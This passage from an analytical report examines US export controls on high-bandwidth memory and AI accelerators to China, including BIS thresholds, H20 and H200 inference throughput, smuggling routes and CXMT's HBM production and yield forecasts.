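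| Etching holes for the through-silicon vias | Tools that etch holes at least 10 times as deep as they are wide, evenly and at more than 7 microns per minute | Sellers to anyone in China |
| Exposing the vias from the back of the wafer | Tools that remove a very precise thickness of silicon | Sellers to anyone in China |

The limits for via etching describe tools for mass production. A tool at the threshold speed takes about seven minutes to etch a hole 5 microns wide and 50 deep, a depth-to-width ratio of 10 to 1. A slower tool could still make working stacks in a laboratory, but not in large numbers at a reasonable cost. BIS didn't impose a China-wide licence requirement on the capacitor tools in the table, because factories also use them for older kinds of chip. It imposed one only on a more advanced insulator tool, for holes more than 200 times as deep as they are wide.

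New foreign direct product rules extend the equipment controls to machines made outside the United States, including machines that merely contain a chip made with American tools. Exporters in some partner countries are exempt, on the grounds that their governments can impose controls themselves. BIS describes no such exemption for HBM stacks. At the same time, BIS added 140 organisations to the Entity List, its list of companies that need special licences (Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024)).

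Many other US goods need a licence if they are going to a factory that makes "advanced-node" chips, so the definition of that term matters a great deal to Chinese memory makers such as CXMT. A DRAM factory used to count as advanced if its chips had a half-pitch (half the distance between neighbouring lines on the chip) of 18 nanometres or less. BIS found that manufacturers could stay above that limit and still fit in more data by making cells more compact or stacking dies. The old definition also did not cover HBM.

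The December rule replaced half-pitch with two other measures. A chip now counts as advanced if its memory cells are smaller than 0.0019 square microns or its density is more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. The cell-size limit changed little for ordinary DRAM, because an 18-nanometre half-pitch gives almost exactly that cell area in the usual layout. For stacked memory, density is the capacity of the whole stack divided by its footprint. A 24-gigabyte HBM3E stack with a footprint of 120 square millimetres has a density of 1.6 gigabits per square millimetre, well above the limit.

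BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) soon widened the definition again. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) gives the new limits as a cell smaller than 0.0026 square microns or a density above 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre. That cell size corresponds to a half-pitch of about 21 nanometres, so the definition now includes older factories.

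BIS also added a third way to qualify, which is to have more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die, probably because vias leave less room for data on each HBM die. One of the eight dies in that HBM3E stack has a density of about 0.20. A factory that made such dies and sent them elsewhere for stacking might have escaped a test based on density alone, but the dies would still qualify by their number of vias.

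### The temporary licence and other changes

The December rule also gave foreign companies with operations in China time to adjust. A temporary general licence let them keep bringing in HBM for assembly, testing and distribution without applying for individual licences. The HBM had to end up with users outside China and certain other countries, or in a product, such as consumer electronics, that was not itself an advanced computing item. The licence was to last until 31 December 2026. *Revision BIS License Type C65* (2024), a notice on filling in export declarations, gives the same date.

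The temporary licence seems to have ended a year early. Its paragraph is blank in BIS's *Part 736*, a copy of the regulations from 15 April 2026. It was still blank on 22 May in BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 736—General Orders*, which lists no amendments from 2026. This may have been a drafting error. BIS (2023) made its changes to the same part of the regulations effective only until 1 January 2026, and the later HBM provisions probably expired with them.

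The lapse matters little for China's supply of HBM, because the temporary licence was never open to Chinese companies. The foreign companies that relied on it must now get an individual licence or meet the conditions of License Exception HBM. Since BIS presumes approval for companies without a Chinese parent, these foreign companies are more likely to face delays than refusals.

In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for certain processors bound for China with case-by-case review, but did not extend the change to bare HBM. A Chinese company therefore has a better chance of getting permission to buy HBM on an American accelerator than to buy the same stacks for a Chinese one.

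## Export limits on finished processors, from arithmetic to memory bandwidth

The United States has limited exports of finished AI processors to China since October 2022, and began limiting exports of the memory stacks inside them two years later. At first, the processor limits depended on how fast a chip could do arithmetic and communicate with other chips, not on its memory bandwidth. NVIDIA could therefore sell China about a million H20s, which have little arithmetic capacity but can generate tokens about as fast as H100s.

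### How the rules measure arithmetic

A chip can perform more operations per second when each one uses fewer bits. US export rules allow for this by multiplying the two figures:

*total processing performance (TPP) = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation*

The H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 1,979 trillion 8-bit ones, and its TPP is about 15,800 either way. A package's TPP includes all of its dies. If TPP varies by precision, the highest value applies.

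The October 2022 rule required a licence only for chips that both scored at least 4,800 on this scale and had links to other chips running at 600 gigabytes per second or more. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, describes it as a ban on chips at least as capable as NVIDIA's A100 from 2020. NVIDIA responded by slowing the links on the A100 and H100 to 400 gigabytes per second and selling the modified chips as the A800 and H800. The H800 kept the H100's full arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth, and Chinese companies could buy it for nearly seven months before the United States blocked it.

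In October 2023, BIS dropped the test of link speed and added a second measure:

*performance density = TPP ÷ area of the logic dies in square millimetres*

Without this measure, a chipmaker could have divided one large processor into several small ones, each below the TPP limit. (BIS later used the same idea for memory stacks.) The new rule had two tiers:

| TPP | Performance density | Treatment of sales to China |
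|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence required |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence required |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Seller must notify BIS first, and may ship if BIS doesn't object |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Same as the row above |

NVIDIA designed the H20 to stay just outside both tiers. Its TPP is 2,368 and its logic die has the same area as the H100's, about 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 2.9.

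The L4, however, needed a licence. Its TPP is only about 1,940, but its die is so small that its density is 6.6. The H20, which the rule let through, is far stronger at decode because its memory bandwidth is 4,000 gigabytes per second, compared with 300 for the L4.

### Eight H20s against eight H100s

An H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory and 4.0 terabytes per second of bandwidth, compared with 80 and 3.35 for the H100. It can perform 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, 15% of the H100's rate. Suppose eight of them run the 70-billion-weight model from the earlier server example, again with 8,192 tokens of context per session:

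*sessions: (768 − 70) ÷ 1.34 = about 520*

*reading: 768 gigabytes ÷ 32 terabytes per second = 24 milliseconds*

*arithmetic: 520 × 140 billion operations ÷ 2,368 trillion per second = 30.7 milliseconds*

*output: 520 tokens ÷ 30.7 milliseconds = about 16,900 tokens per second*

That is 95% of the H100 server's output, although each user gets 33 tokens per second instead of 42. On the H20 server, the arithmetic takes longer than reading from memory, so this is a rare case in which decode for an ordinary model is compute-bound. The calculation leaves out the arithmetic for attention. Including it would not change the H100 server's output, but would lower the H20 server's to about 14,700 tokens per second, or 83% of the H100 server's.

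The comparison depends heavily on context length. The table also includes the H200, which combines the H100's logic die with 141 gigabytes of newer memory that has a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second.

| Context per session (tokens) | Eight H100s (tokens/s) | Eight H20s (tokens/s) | Eight H200s (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 71,100 | 16,900 | 107,300 |
| 8,192 | 17,750 | 16,900 | 26,800 |
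| 32,768 | 4,440 | 5,420 | 6,710 |
| 131,072 | 1,110 | 1,350 | 1,680 |

In short conversations, the H20 server's arithmetic speed limits its output to 16,900 tokens per second, while the H100 server produces four times as much. The H20 server overtakes the H100 server at around 10,000 tokens of context. With long contexts, it produces 22% more because it has more memory and bandwidth.

In April 2025, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, said the H20 was 20% faster than the H100 at inference. That figure matches the difference in memory bandwidth and holds for long-context decode, which agents and reasoning models do a lot of, but not for inference in general.

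### Prompts and training

The H20 is much worse at prefill. One H20 takes 1.9 seconds to process a 4,000-token prompt, while an H100 takes 0.28 seconds. If a user sends a new 100,000-token document, eight H20s need at least 11 seconds before the first word of the answer, while eight H100s need less than 2.

When the same chips handle both phases, prefill also takes time away from decode. DeepSeek's published traffic included 1.6 uncached prompt tokens for every output token. At that ratio, the H20 server in the 8,192-token example could produce about 6,500 output tokens per second and the H100 server about 14,200, so the H20 server's throughput drops from 95% of the H100 server's to 46%. An operator could recover much of this loss by using the H20s only for decode and running prefill on other chips, such as H800s from before the ban or Chinese accelerators with slower memory.

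Pretraining slows the most. The training run for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would take 10,000 H100s about 13 days, but the same number of H20s would need about 12 weeks. Reinforcement learning falls between pretraining and pure decode because so much of it is decode.

### The April 2025 letters

In April 2025 BIS wrote to NVIDIA that the H20 now needed an export licence, a requirement it can impose by letter without publishing a rule. IFP had just urged BIS to require one under an older restriction on supercomputers. Chinese companies had ordered about 1.3 million H20s for $16 billion. To stay under the supercomputer limit, they would have had to spread the chips over some 500 data centres with fewer than 2,700 in each, which IFP considered implausible.

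The letters introduced limits on bandwidth. The Financial Times reported that month that Intel, which also sells AI chips, had told Chinese customers that a chip would need a licence if it met any of these conditions:

- memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second
- bandwidth to other chips of at least 1,100 gigabytes per second
- at least 1,700 gigabytes per second for the two combined

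The H20's memory bandwidth was almost three times the first limit.

NVIDIA again designed chips to fit within the limit, first the RTX 6000D and then the RTX PRO 5500. Both use GDDR7, a type of graphics memory, instead of HBM. 中华网's *84GB GDDR7！英伟达RTX PRO 5500 Blackwell专业显卡登场* (2026) lists the RTX PRO 5500 with 84 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 1,398 gigabytes per second, just under the reported limit of 1,400.

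Eight of these cards could hold about 450 sessions in the server example but would need 60 milliseconds to read their memory. They could therefore produce at most 7,500 tokens per second (17 per user), 42% of the H100 server's output. Real output would probably be lower because NVIDIA built the card for workstations, not for large groups of linked chips.

The bandwidth limit makes decode more expensive but doesn't cap the total bandwidth China can buy. BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) puts the price at about $11,400 per card, or $8,200 per terabyte per second of bandwidth, compared with about $3,100 for the H20 orders of 2025. Memory capacity costs nearly the same per gigabyte on both cards.

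ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500s, and orders from all Chinese customers exceed 6 million. *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies want the cards mainly for inference. A year earlier, Chinese companies showed little interest in the similar RTX 6000D because they hoped Washington would allow something better.

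For now, production limits these sales more than the export rules do. One source for the BNN Bloomberg report expected NVIDIA to deliver only 5% to 10% of the quantities ordered. A later Tom's Hardware report, *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*, puts the share at about 1%, or roughly 60,000 cards. Commercial deliveries are due to begin in early 2027.

### The reversal and the January 2026 rule

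The licence requirement for the H20 stopped sales for only a few months. In July 2025 the Trump administration said it would grant licences, and in August it agreed to do so in return for 15% of the revenue. By then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip. NVIDIA sold only about $50 million worth of H20s, perhaps 4,000 chips, in the three months to late October.

In December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would also allow sales of the H200. BIS implemented this in a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026 and replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The table compares several accelerators with these limits.

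| Accelerator | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes/s) | Within both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| NVIDIA H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | Yes |
| NVIDIA H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| NVIDIA B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

BIS names the H200 and the MI325X as examples, and it seems to have set the limits just above the MI325X. The B200 exceeds both limits, so the bandwidth limit makes no difference for these three chips. It would matter for a chip like the H20 but with the B200's memory, which would have a very low TPP but twice the H20's bandwidth.

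NVIDIA couldn't use the new policy for a chip like that anyway. It covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so a company can't design a new chip to fit under the limits, as NVIDIA did under earlier limits with the H800 and the H20.

Several other conditions apply to each licence:

- Sales of a chip to China can't exceed half of the number sold to customers in the United States.
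- The exporter must certify that the sales won't delay American orders or use factory capacity that American customers need.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment.
- The buyer must screen its own customers and keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely.

The policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Chips shipped to China from another country still face a presumption of denial, as do chips for a Chinese company's data centre elsewhere, such as in Malaysia. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so NVIDIA has to bring the chips into the United States first, which lets the US government collect a 25% tariff on them.

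### How many chips reached China

IFP estimated in April 2025 that China had roughly 1 million H20s. NVIDIA reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter that ended that month, which would be about 370,000 chips at the per-chip price of the large pending order. IFP may have already counted some of them. Later sales were tiny, so the total is probably between 1 million and 1.4 million.

Far fewer H200s have arrived. Washington approved sales to 10 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) still described deliveries as negligible. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 in the following weeks, according to *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). By early November, several large internet companies had each received about that many,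 which suggests a total of perhaps 30,000 to 60,000 in mainland China.

Beijing was the main obstacle to H200 deliveries. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites two people who estimated that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Chinese officials had reportedly told companies in July that they could buy limited quantities for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, and should favour Chinese processors for inference. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that US licences allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Hong Kong doesn't have enough power for companies to simply use the chips there, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

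The figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's accounts. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. For 600,000 chips, that would be $4,000 each, a third of the price of the weaker H20. At a more plausible price of $25,000 to $30,000, those sales would cover 80,000 to 96,000 chips. Either NVIDIA hadn't yet counted most of the stockpile as sold or the two sources overstated its size.

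Using the reported numbers, China's access to memory through these chips looks like this:

| Chips | Number | Memory (petabytes) | Bandwidth (exabytes/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20s in China | 1 to 1.4 million | 96–134 | 4.0–5.6 |
| H200s on the mainland | 30,000 to 60,000 | 4–8 | 0.1–0.3 |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | 85 | 2.9 |

China bought most of its H20s without needing American permission, and their combined bandwidth is many times that of the H200s it has let in. If the Hong Kong stockpile is as large as reported, it would add 50% to 70% to the mainland's total bandwidth from these two chips. The increase in arithmetic capacity would be far larger, at about four times the capacity of a million H20s.

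The stockpile may not grow. On 17 November 2026, Colette Kress, then NVIDIA's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether sales would resume. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes the company's new chair, Harvey Jones, on how national security concerns are changing its market.

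### Smuggled and rented chips

Nobody knows how many advanced chips reach China illegally. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. That range is too wide to support much of a conclusion about inference capacity. At the low end, smuggling would matter little compared with a million H20s, while at the high end it would be one of China's main sources of fast memory. Smuggled chips are also usually better than the H20 at prefill and training.

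Prices suggest that illegal supply falls well short of demand. AsiaOne cites one person who said that sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s by the end of October 2026, about three times the price a year earlier. Sellers were asking more than 20 million yuan for servers with newer Blackwell chips that fall under US export controls. Three people also described small shipments of H200s through intermediaries and indirect routes but gave no numbers.

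American officials have paid more attention to Southeast Asia, where Chinese companies can obtain or rent chips. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that lawmakers are examining how officials handled a suspected diversion of NVIDIA chips, which Singapore has also investigated. The remote-access rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for exports to five more countries, which Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026) lists as Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil.

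A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia to serve users in China, with a short delay for the data to travel. A Chinese import ban or a US export ban doesn't prevent this unless it also covers remote use.

### The arguments over selling

IFP opposed H20 sales because inference has become part of developing advanced models as well as deploying them. Developers use inference to produce training data and run reinforcement learning, and reasoning models give better answers by generating more tokens. The pending order would have more than doubled China's supply of H20s. IFP also argued that every H20 took up factory capacity that NVIDIA could have used for American customers, and that Huawei couldn't fill the gap because it had enough dies and HBM for only about a million of its best accelerators.

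IFP proposed either restricting any data-centre chip packaged with HBM that would need a licence if exported separately, or adding memory bandwidth to the metrics in the rules. BIS has now done something like the second, though its bandwidth limit is a ceiling on what it may approve, not a general licence requirement.

McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues against selling the H200 to China. Even if Huawei increased production from 800,000 accelerators in 2025 to 4 million in 2027, their total computing power would fall from 5% of NVIDIA's to 2%. Selling China 3 million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. McGuire expects that this would help Chinese developers catch up with American ones and let Chinese cloud companies compete abroad.

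These comparisons measure computing power by TPP, which overstates the H200's advantage over the H20 for inference. The H200 has 6.7 times the H20's TPP but only 1.2 times its bandwidth. In the server example, the H200 produces 24% more tokens than the H20 when contexts are long. McGuire's case is much stronger for training and prefill, where the full factor of 6.7 applies.

Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's best-known advocate for selling to China, said in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He said the restrictions had cut NVIDIA's share of China's data-centre AI chip market from nearly all of it to almost nothing. Supporters of selling to China argue that the restrictions leave the market to Huawei, which can use the revenue to improve its chips, and that Chinese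 developers who would have written software for NVIDIA's chips write it for Huawei's instead.

The effect of exports depends largely on whether an imported accelerator replaces a Chinese one or adds to the total. As long as Chinese companies want more accelerators than Huawei can make, imports mostly add to the total. Huawei can sell everything it produces, so NVIDIA's sales take little revenue from it and increase China's inference capacity. If Chinese production catches up with demand, the supporters' argument becomes stronger, because each import would then take a sale from a Chinese company.

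Beijing's behaviour is some evidence for the supporters' view that American chips hold back Chinese ones. McGuire dismissed its refusal of the H20 as almost certainly a tactic to get permission for better chips. But when Washington approved the much better H200, Beijing let in only a small number. Bargaining may explain part of this, but Beijing's instruction to use Chinese processors for inference suggests it is also willing to accept less capacity now to build its own industry.

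## How much high-bandwidth memory China has obtained and made since the controls

Chinese chipmakers need HBM as well as logic dies to make processors for inference. Since the United States restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024, they have relied on stacks bought earlier, smuggled stacks, and a small but growing number made in China. Neither the companies nor the governments involved publish totals, so nearly all the numbers are analysts' estimates.

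### Thirteen million stacks before the deadline

Most of China's foreign HBM arrived before the controls took full effect. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, put the total at 13 million stacks, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks in the four weeks between the rule's announcement and its compliance deadline. It had failed to win orders for the leading Western accelerators, so it sold to Chinese customers, who passed the stacks on to Huawei. According to AI Frontiers, US officials had been signalling the rule for nine months before it was announced.

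Huawei's main accelerator of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so 13 million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million accelerators. Each stack has 16 gigabytes of memory and roughly 400 gigabytes per second of bandwidth, which gives a total of 208 petabytes and 5.2 exabytes per second. That is about the same total bandwidth as that of all the H20s NVIDIA sold to China, and considerably more memory.

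The research institute Epoch AI has estimated where the stacks went. It assumes that Huawei got 80% of them and that a fifth of its accelerators failed in packaging, which wastes the memory on them. Its assumptions work out as follows:

| | Stacks (millions) |
|---|---|
| Bought before the controls | 13.0 |
| Went to companies other than Huawei | 2.6 |
| Used for about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs, with four stacks each | 1.5 |
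| Used for about 610,000 Ascend 910Cs, with eight stacks each | 6.1 |
| Left at Huawei at the start of 2026 | 2.8 |

The remaining 2.8 million stacks would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use them all in 2026. If Huawei got 70% of the stacks instead of 80%, only 1.5 million would have been left, enough for 150,000 chips.

### Stacks attached to simple chips

Some HBM kept reaching China after the deadline. In late 2024 and early 2025, several Taiwanese companies reportedly attached Samsung stacks loosely to very simple processors. The rule doesn't cover HBM that shares a package with a processor, so the product looked legal, and the buyer in China could remove the stacks and use them elsewhere. Patel and colleagues name CoAsia Electronics and Faraday as suppliers of such chips. They say they reported the trade privately in January 2025 and exposed it publicly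 later. They also say it appeared to have stopped by September, judging by the two companies' revenue, which had returned to normal.

Epoch AI uses the same revenue figures to estimate how much HBM reached China. It treats any revenue above the companies' usual level as HBM sales to China, converts that money to gigabytes at $15 each, and assumes that 80% of the memory went to Huawei. The estimate for 2025 is enough memory for about 150,000 910Cs, which would correspond to roughly $450 million of sales if a fifth of the chips failed in packaging. The estimate for 2026 is enough for 80,000 of a newer chip, the Ascend 950DT.

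Epoch AI calls this estimate highly speculative. It could be too high, because revenue can rise for ordinary reasons, or too low, because other smugglers wouldn't appear in these two companies' accounts. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) cites a Reuters report that HBM can cost several times the normal price through unofficial channels. If the distributors charged $45 per gigabyte, the same revenue would correspond to a third as much memory.

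Other routes were still open in mid-2026. *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) reports that some Chinese companies still get HBM3 through foreign offices or partners in third countries. Some intermediaries ship partly assembled modules that don't count as finished accelerators, and Chinese firms then recover the memory and package it with their own logic dies. But HBM is so scarce worldwide that the three big suppliers can legally sell everything they make, so they have less reason to risk a violation than Samsung had for selling to China in 2024.

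### CXMT's progress from HBM2 to HBM3E

Most of the HBM made in China comes from ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which the entrepreneur Zhu Yiming and the city government of Hefei founded in 2016. It is now the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker. Its share of global DRAM revenue doubled in a year, to 10% in the second quarter of 2026, as 장 (2026) reports in *中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%*. HBM has contributed almost nothing to this growth. Wang and colleagues estimate that at the end of 2025 CXMT used only 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers per month for HBM. (A wafer is the round slice of silicon on which a factory makes hundreds of dies at once.)

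In February 2026, AI Frontiers said CXMT was still making HBM2, which dates from 2016, while developing HBM3. In June, Wang and colleagues found that the company was struggling to produce eight-layer HBM3 reliably. They thought CXMT might skip HBM3 because customers would want HBM3E by 2027.

CXMT moved on to HBM3E that summer and was making small quantities, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* adds that two Chinese chip designers, Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head, were testing the stacks and might use them in commercial products in 2027.

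The main problem is yield, the share of output that works. Wang and colleagues model it for eight-layer HBM3 in two stages. About 35% of the memory dies work when they leave the wafer, and about 70% of the stacks built from good dies survive stacking and packaging:

*0.35 × 0.70 = about 25%*

If each die is 120 square millimetres, about 530 fit on a standard wafer. About 185 of them work, enough for 23 stacks, of which 16 are usable. At the 70% yield that analysts attribute to SK hynix, the same wafer would produce about 46 stacks.

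The table shows the yields that different sources gave during 2026. 林 (2026) reports the two December estimates in *長鑫HBM傳量產 良率4成優於預期*.

| Date | Who gave the figure | Product | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Wang and colleagues | HBM3, eight layers | About 25% |
| October | Two people who spoke to Reuters | HBM3E | 20–30% |
| 3 December | Nomura, a Japanese bank | HBM, after final testing | About 25% |
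| 5 December | Morgan Stanley | HBM3E | About 40% |

Morgan Stanley also says that CXMT began mass production of HBM3E in November. The two banks' yield figures may measure different things, since Nomura counts only stacks that pass the final test. If they measure the same thing, the difference is important, because a 40% yield produces 60% more stacks from the same wafers than a 25% yield. Even 25% would be a reasonable start, since Samsung and SK hynix reportedly got only 10% to 20% when they began making HBM3E in 2024, according to 快科技's *国产HBM3e内存终于量产了* (2026).

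A CXMT stack that passes its tests may still be slower than a foreign one. One of Reuters' sources said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK hynix's HBM3. At the top speeds of the two generations, that would mean about a third less bandwidth per stack. The source also expected CXMT's stacks to cost more than comparable foreign ones.

Morgan Stanley expects the yield to reach 50% to 70% by the second quarter of 2027, and domestic HBM3E to supply about 800,000 accelerators that year. More than 80% of the AI chips that China ships in 2027 would still lack domestic HBM3E. CXMT also needs a place to assemble the stacks, but its 17.1-billion-yuan packaging plant in Shanghai has been delayed from mid-2026 to the end of that year.

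### How CXMT got its equipment

CXMT depends on imported tools, including lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML and other equipment from American and Japanese firms. It expected the United States to put it on the Entity List in 2024, so it bought several years' worth of equipment. According to an analysis cited by AI Frontiers, CXMT probably has enough to make HBM through 2026 or 2027. After that, it would find it harder to expand production and develop newer generations of HBM.

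BIS left CXMT off the Entity List when it added companies in December 2024, although CXMT had the best chance of replacing the high-bandwidth memory that the same package of controls blocked. AI Frontiers attributes the omission to lobbying by Japan on behalf of Tokyo Electron, a chip-equipment maker that gets 45% of its revenue from China. CXMT went on a narrower list, which only stops the US military from doing business with it. BIS considered adding CXMT to the Entity List in 2025 but seems to have dropped the idea during trade talks with China, and had still not added it as of February 2026.

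Listing CXMT would hurt it less than it might seem. Patel and colleagues point out that CXMT can still get first-rate tools for through-silicon vias from Japanese suppliers, which are exempt from the American rules. The restricted machines for bonding the layers matter less, because older ones do the same job more slowly at little extra cost. Chinese packaging companies such as JCET and Tongfu are also building capacity for vias and stacking, so CXMT could send its wafers to them. Patel and colleagues therefore want equipment controls to cover all of China, not just one company.

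### Three estimates for 2026

Estimates of China's HBM production in 2026 differ by a factor of more than four. Patel and colleagues forecast in September 2025 that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910C chips. AI Frontiers forecast in February 2026 that China would produce 7 million "dies", mainly HBM3, enough for about 600,000 chips.

That second figure must mean stacks. AI Frontiers assumes eight stacks per chip and a 70% yield for the finished chips:

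*7 million × 0.70 ÷ 8 = about 610,000 chips*

If the 7 million were single memory dies in stacks of eight, they would make only 875,000 stacks, or about 77,000 chips.

Epoch AI estimates that domestic HBM will be enough for 240,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026. At four stacks each, that is 960,000 stacks in working chips. The total rises to about 1.6 million after adding a fifth for packaging losses and the share that Epoch AI expects to go to other chip designers.

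Timing explains most of the gap between Epoch AI's estimate and AI Frontiers' 7 million. Epoch AI starts from an estimate that CXMT will use 30,000 wafers per month for HBM in 2026, but treats this as the rate at the end of the year, up from 5,000 a year earlier. It also allows five months for a wafer to become part of a finished accelerator, so wafers that enter the factory after July don't count towards 2026. Without these two adjustments, Epoch AI's figure would be four times as high, at about 6 million stacks. The lower figure is more realistic for 2026, but if CXMT keeps up the year-end rate, its output in 2027 should be several times larger.

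Comparing stack counts can also mislead, because stacks differ in capacity. The stockpiled Samsung stacks hold 16 gigabytes each, while the 950DT needs 24-gigabyte stacks. At that size, Epoch AI's 1.6 million domestic stacks would hold as much data as 2.4 million of Samsung's.

Domestic HBM goes into only a small part of Huawei's total production, which Epoch AI estimates at 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected the same number. Half of the chips are 950PRs, which use slower memory instead of HBM. The last two columns below show Epoch AI's chip counts multiplied by each chip's memory and bandwidth.

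| Chip and source of its memory | Number | Memory (petabytes) | Bandwidth (exabytes/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR, slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 96 | 1.2 |
| 910C, stockpiled HBM | 430,000 | 55 | 1.4 |
| 950DT, Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 23 | 1.0 |
| 950DT, smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 8 | 0.3 |
| Total | 1,500,000 | 182 | 3.9 |

(The 430,000 910Cs include 150,000 that Huawei can make only because smuggled memory let it save part of its stockpile in 2025.)

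In one year Huawei would add almost as much memory bandwidth as a million H20s. But foreign HBM provides about 45% of that bandwidth, and Chinese HBM only a quarter. Once the stockpile is gone, Huawei has to replace the 910C's share to keep adding bandwidth at the same rate. That would require CXMT to more than double the number of stacks it supplies to Huawei.

### Which forecasts failed

Patel and colleagues expected the foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025. They forecast that Huawei would make 805,000 Ascends in 2025 and, without smuggling, fewer in 2026. If it depended on domestic HBM, they expected it to make fewer than a million in 2026. If Epoch AI and the Wall Street Journal are roughly right, Huawei will instead make nearly twice as many in 2026 as in 2025.

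Patel and colleagues forecast domestic production of 2 million stacks, which is close to Epoch AI's figure. But they overlooked how many stacks Huawei would have left, and they dismissed slower kinds of memory as unsuitable for leading models and large-scale inference. Huawei then put slower memory on half of its chips. The number of Ascends with HBM fell from about 805,000 to 750,000, a much smaller drop than the forecast implied.

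IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* repeats a September 2025 Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend line. Epoch AI now expects Huawei to make 430,000 910Cs but 1.5 million Ascend chips in total, which would use about 3 million dies because each chip has two. A shortage of HBM would explain why Huawei is expected to make fewer of the older 910C than planned but far more dies.

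The AI Frontiers forecast of 7 million stacks is almost certainly wrong too. It assumed most of the stacks would be HBM3, which CXMT still couldn't make reliably in June. Mass production of HBM3E began only in November.

Some forecasts were too low. Wang and colleagues estimated a 25% yield for HBM3 and expected a lower one for HBM3E, but no later report gives an HBM3E yield clearly below 25%, and Morgan Stanley's estimate is well above it. A forecast based on CXMT's HBM2 production at the start of 2026 would also have badly underestimated the company.

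### Projections for 2028 and 2030

Epoch AI projects how many accelerators Huawei could make using only Chinese HBM, from CXMT and a smaller company, XMC. It uses Wang and colleagues' forecast that CXMT will increase the wafers it uses for HBM from 30,000 per month at the end of 2026 to 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. In the projection, Huawei's share of CXMT's output falls from 75% to 65% over the same period as other Chinese designers compete for it. Accelerator output is given here as the number of H100s with the same total bandwidth.

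| With Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output by memory bandwidth (H100 equivalents) | 0.3 million | 2.8 million |
| Share of NVIDIA's output by memory bandwidth | 1.4% | 3.2% |
| Share of NVIDIA's output by arithmetic | About 0.5% | About 1% |

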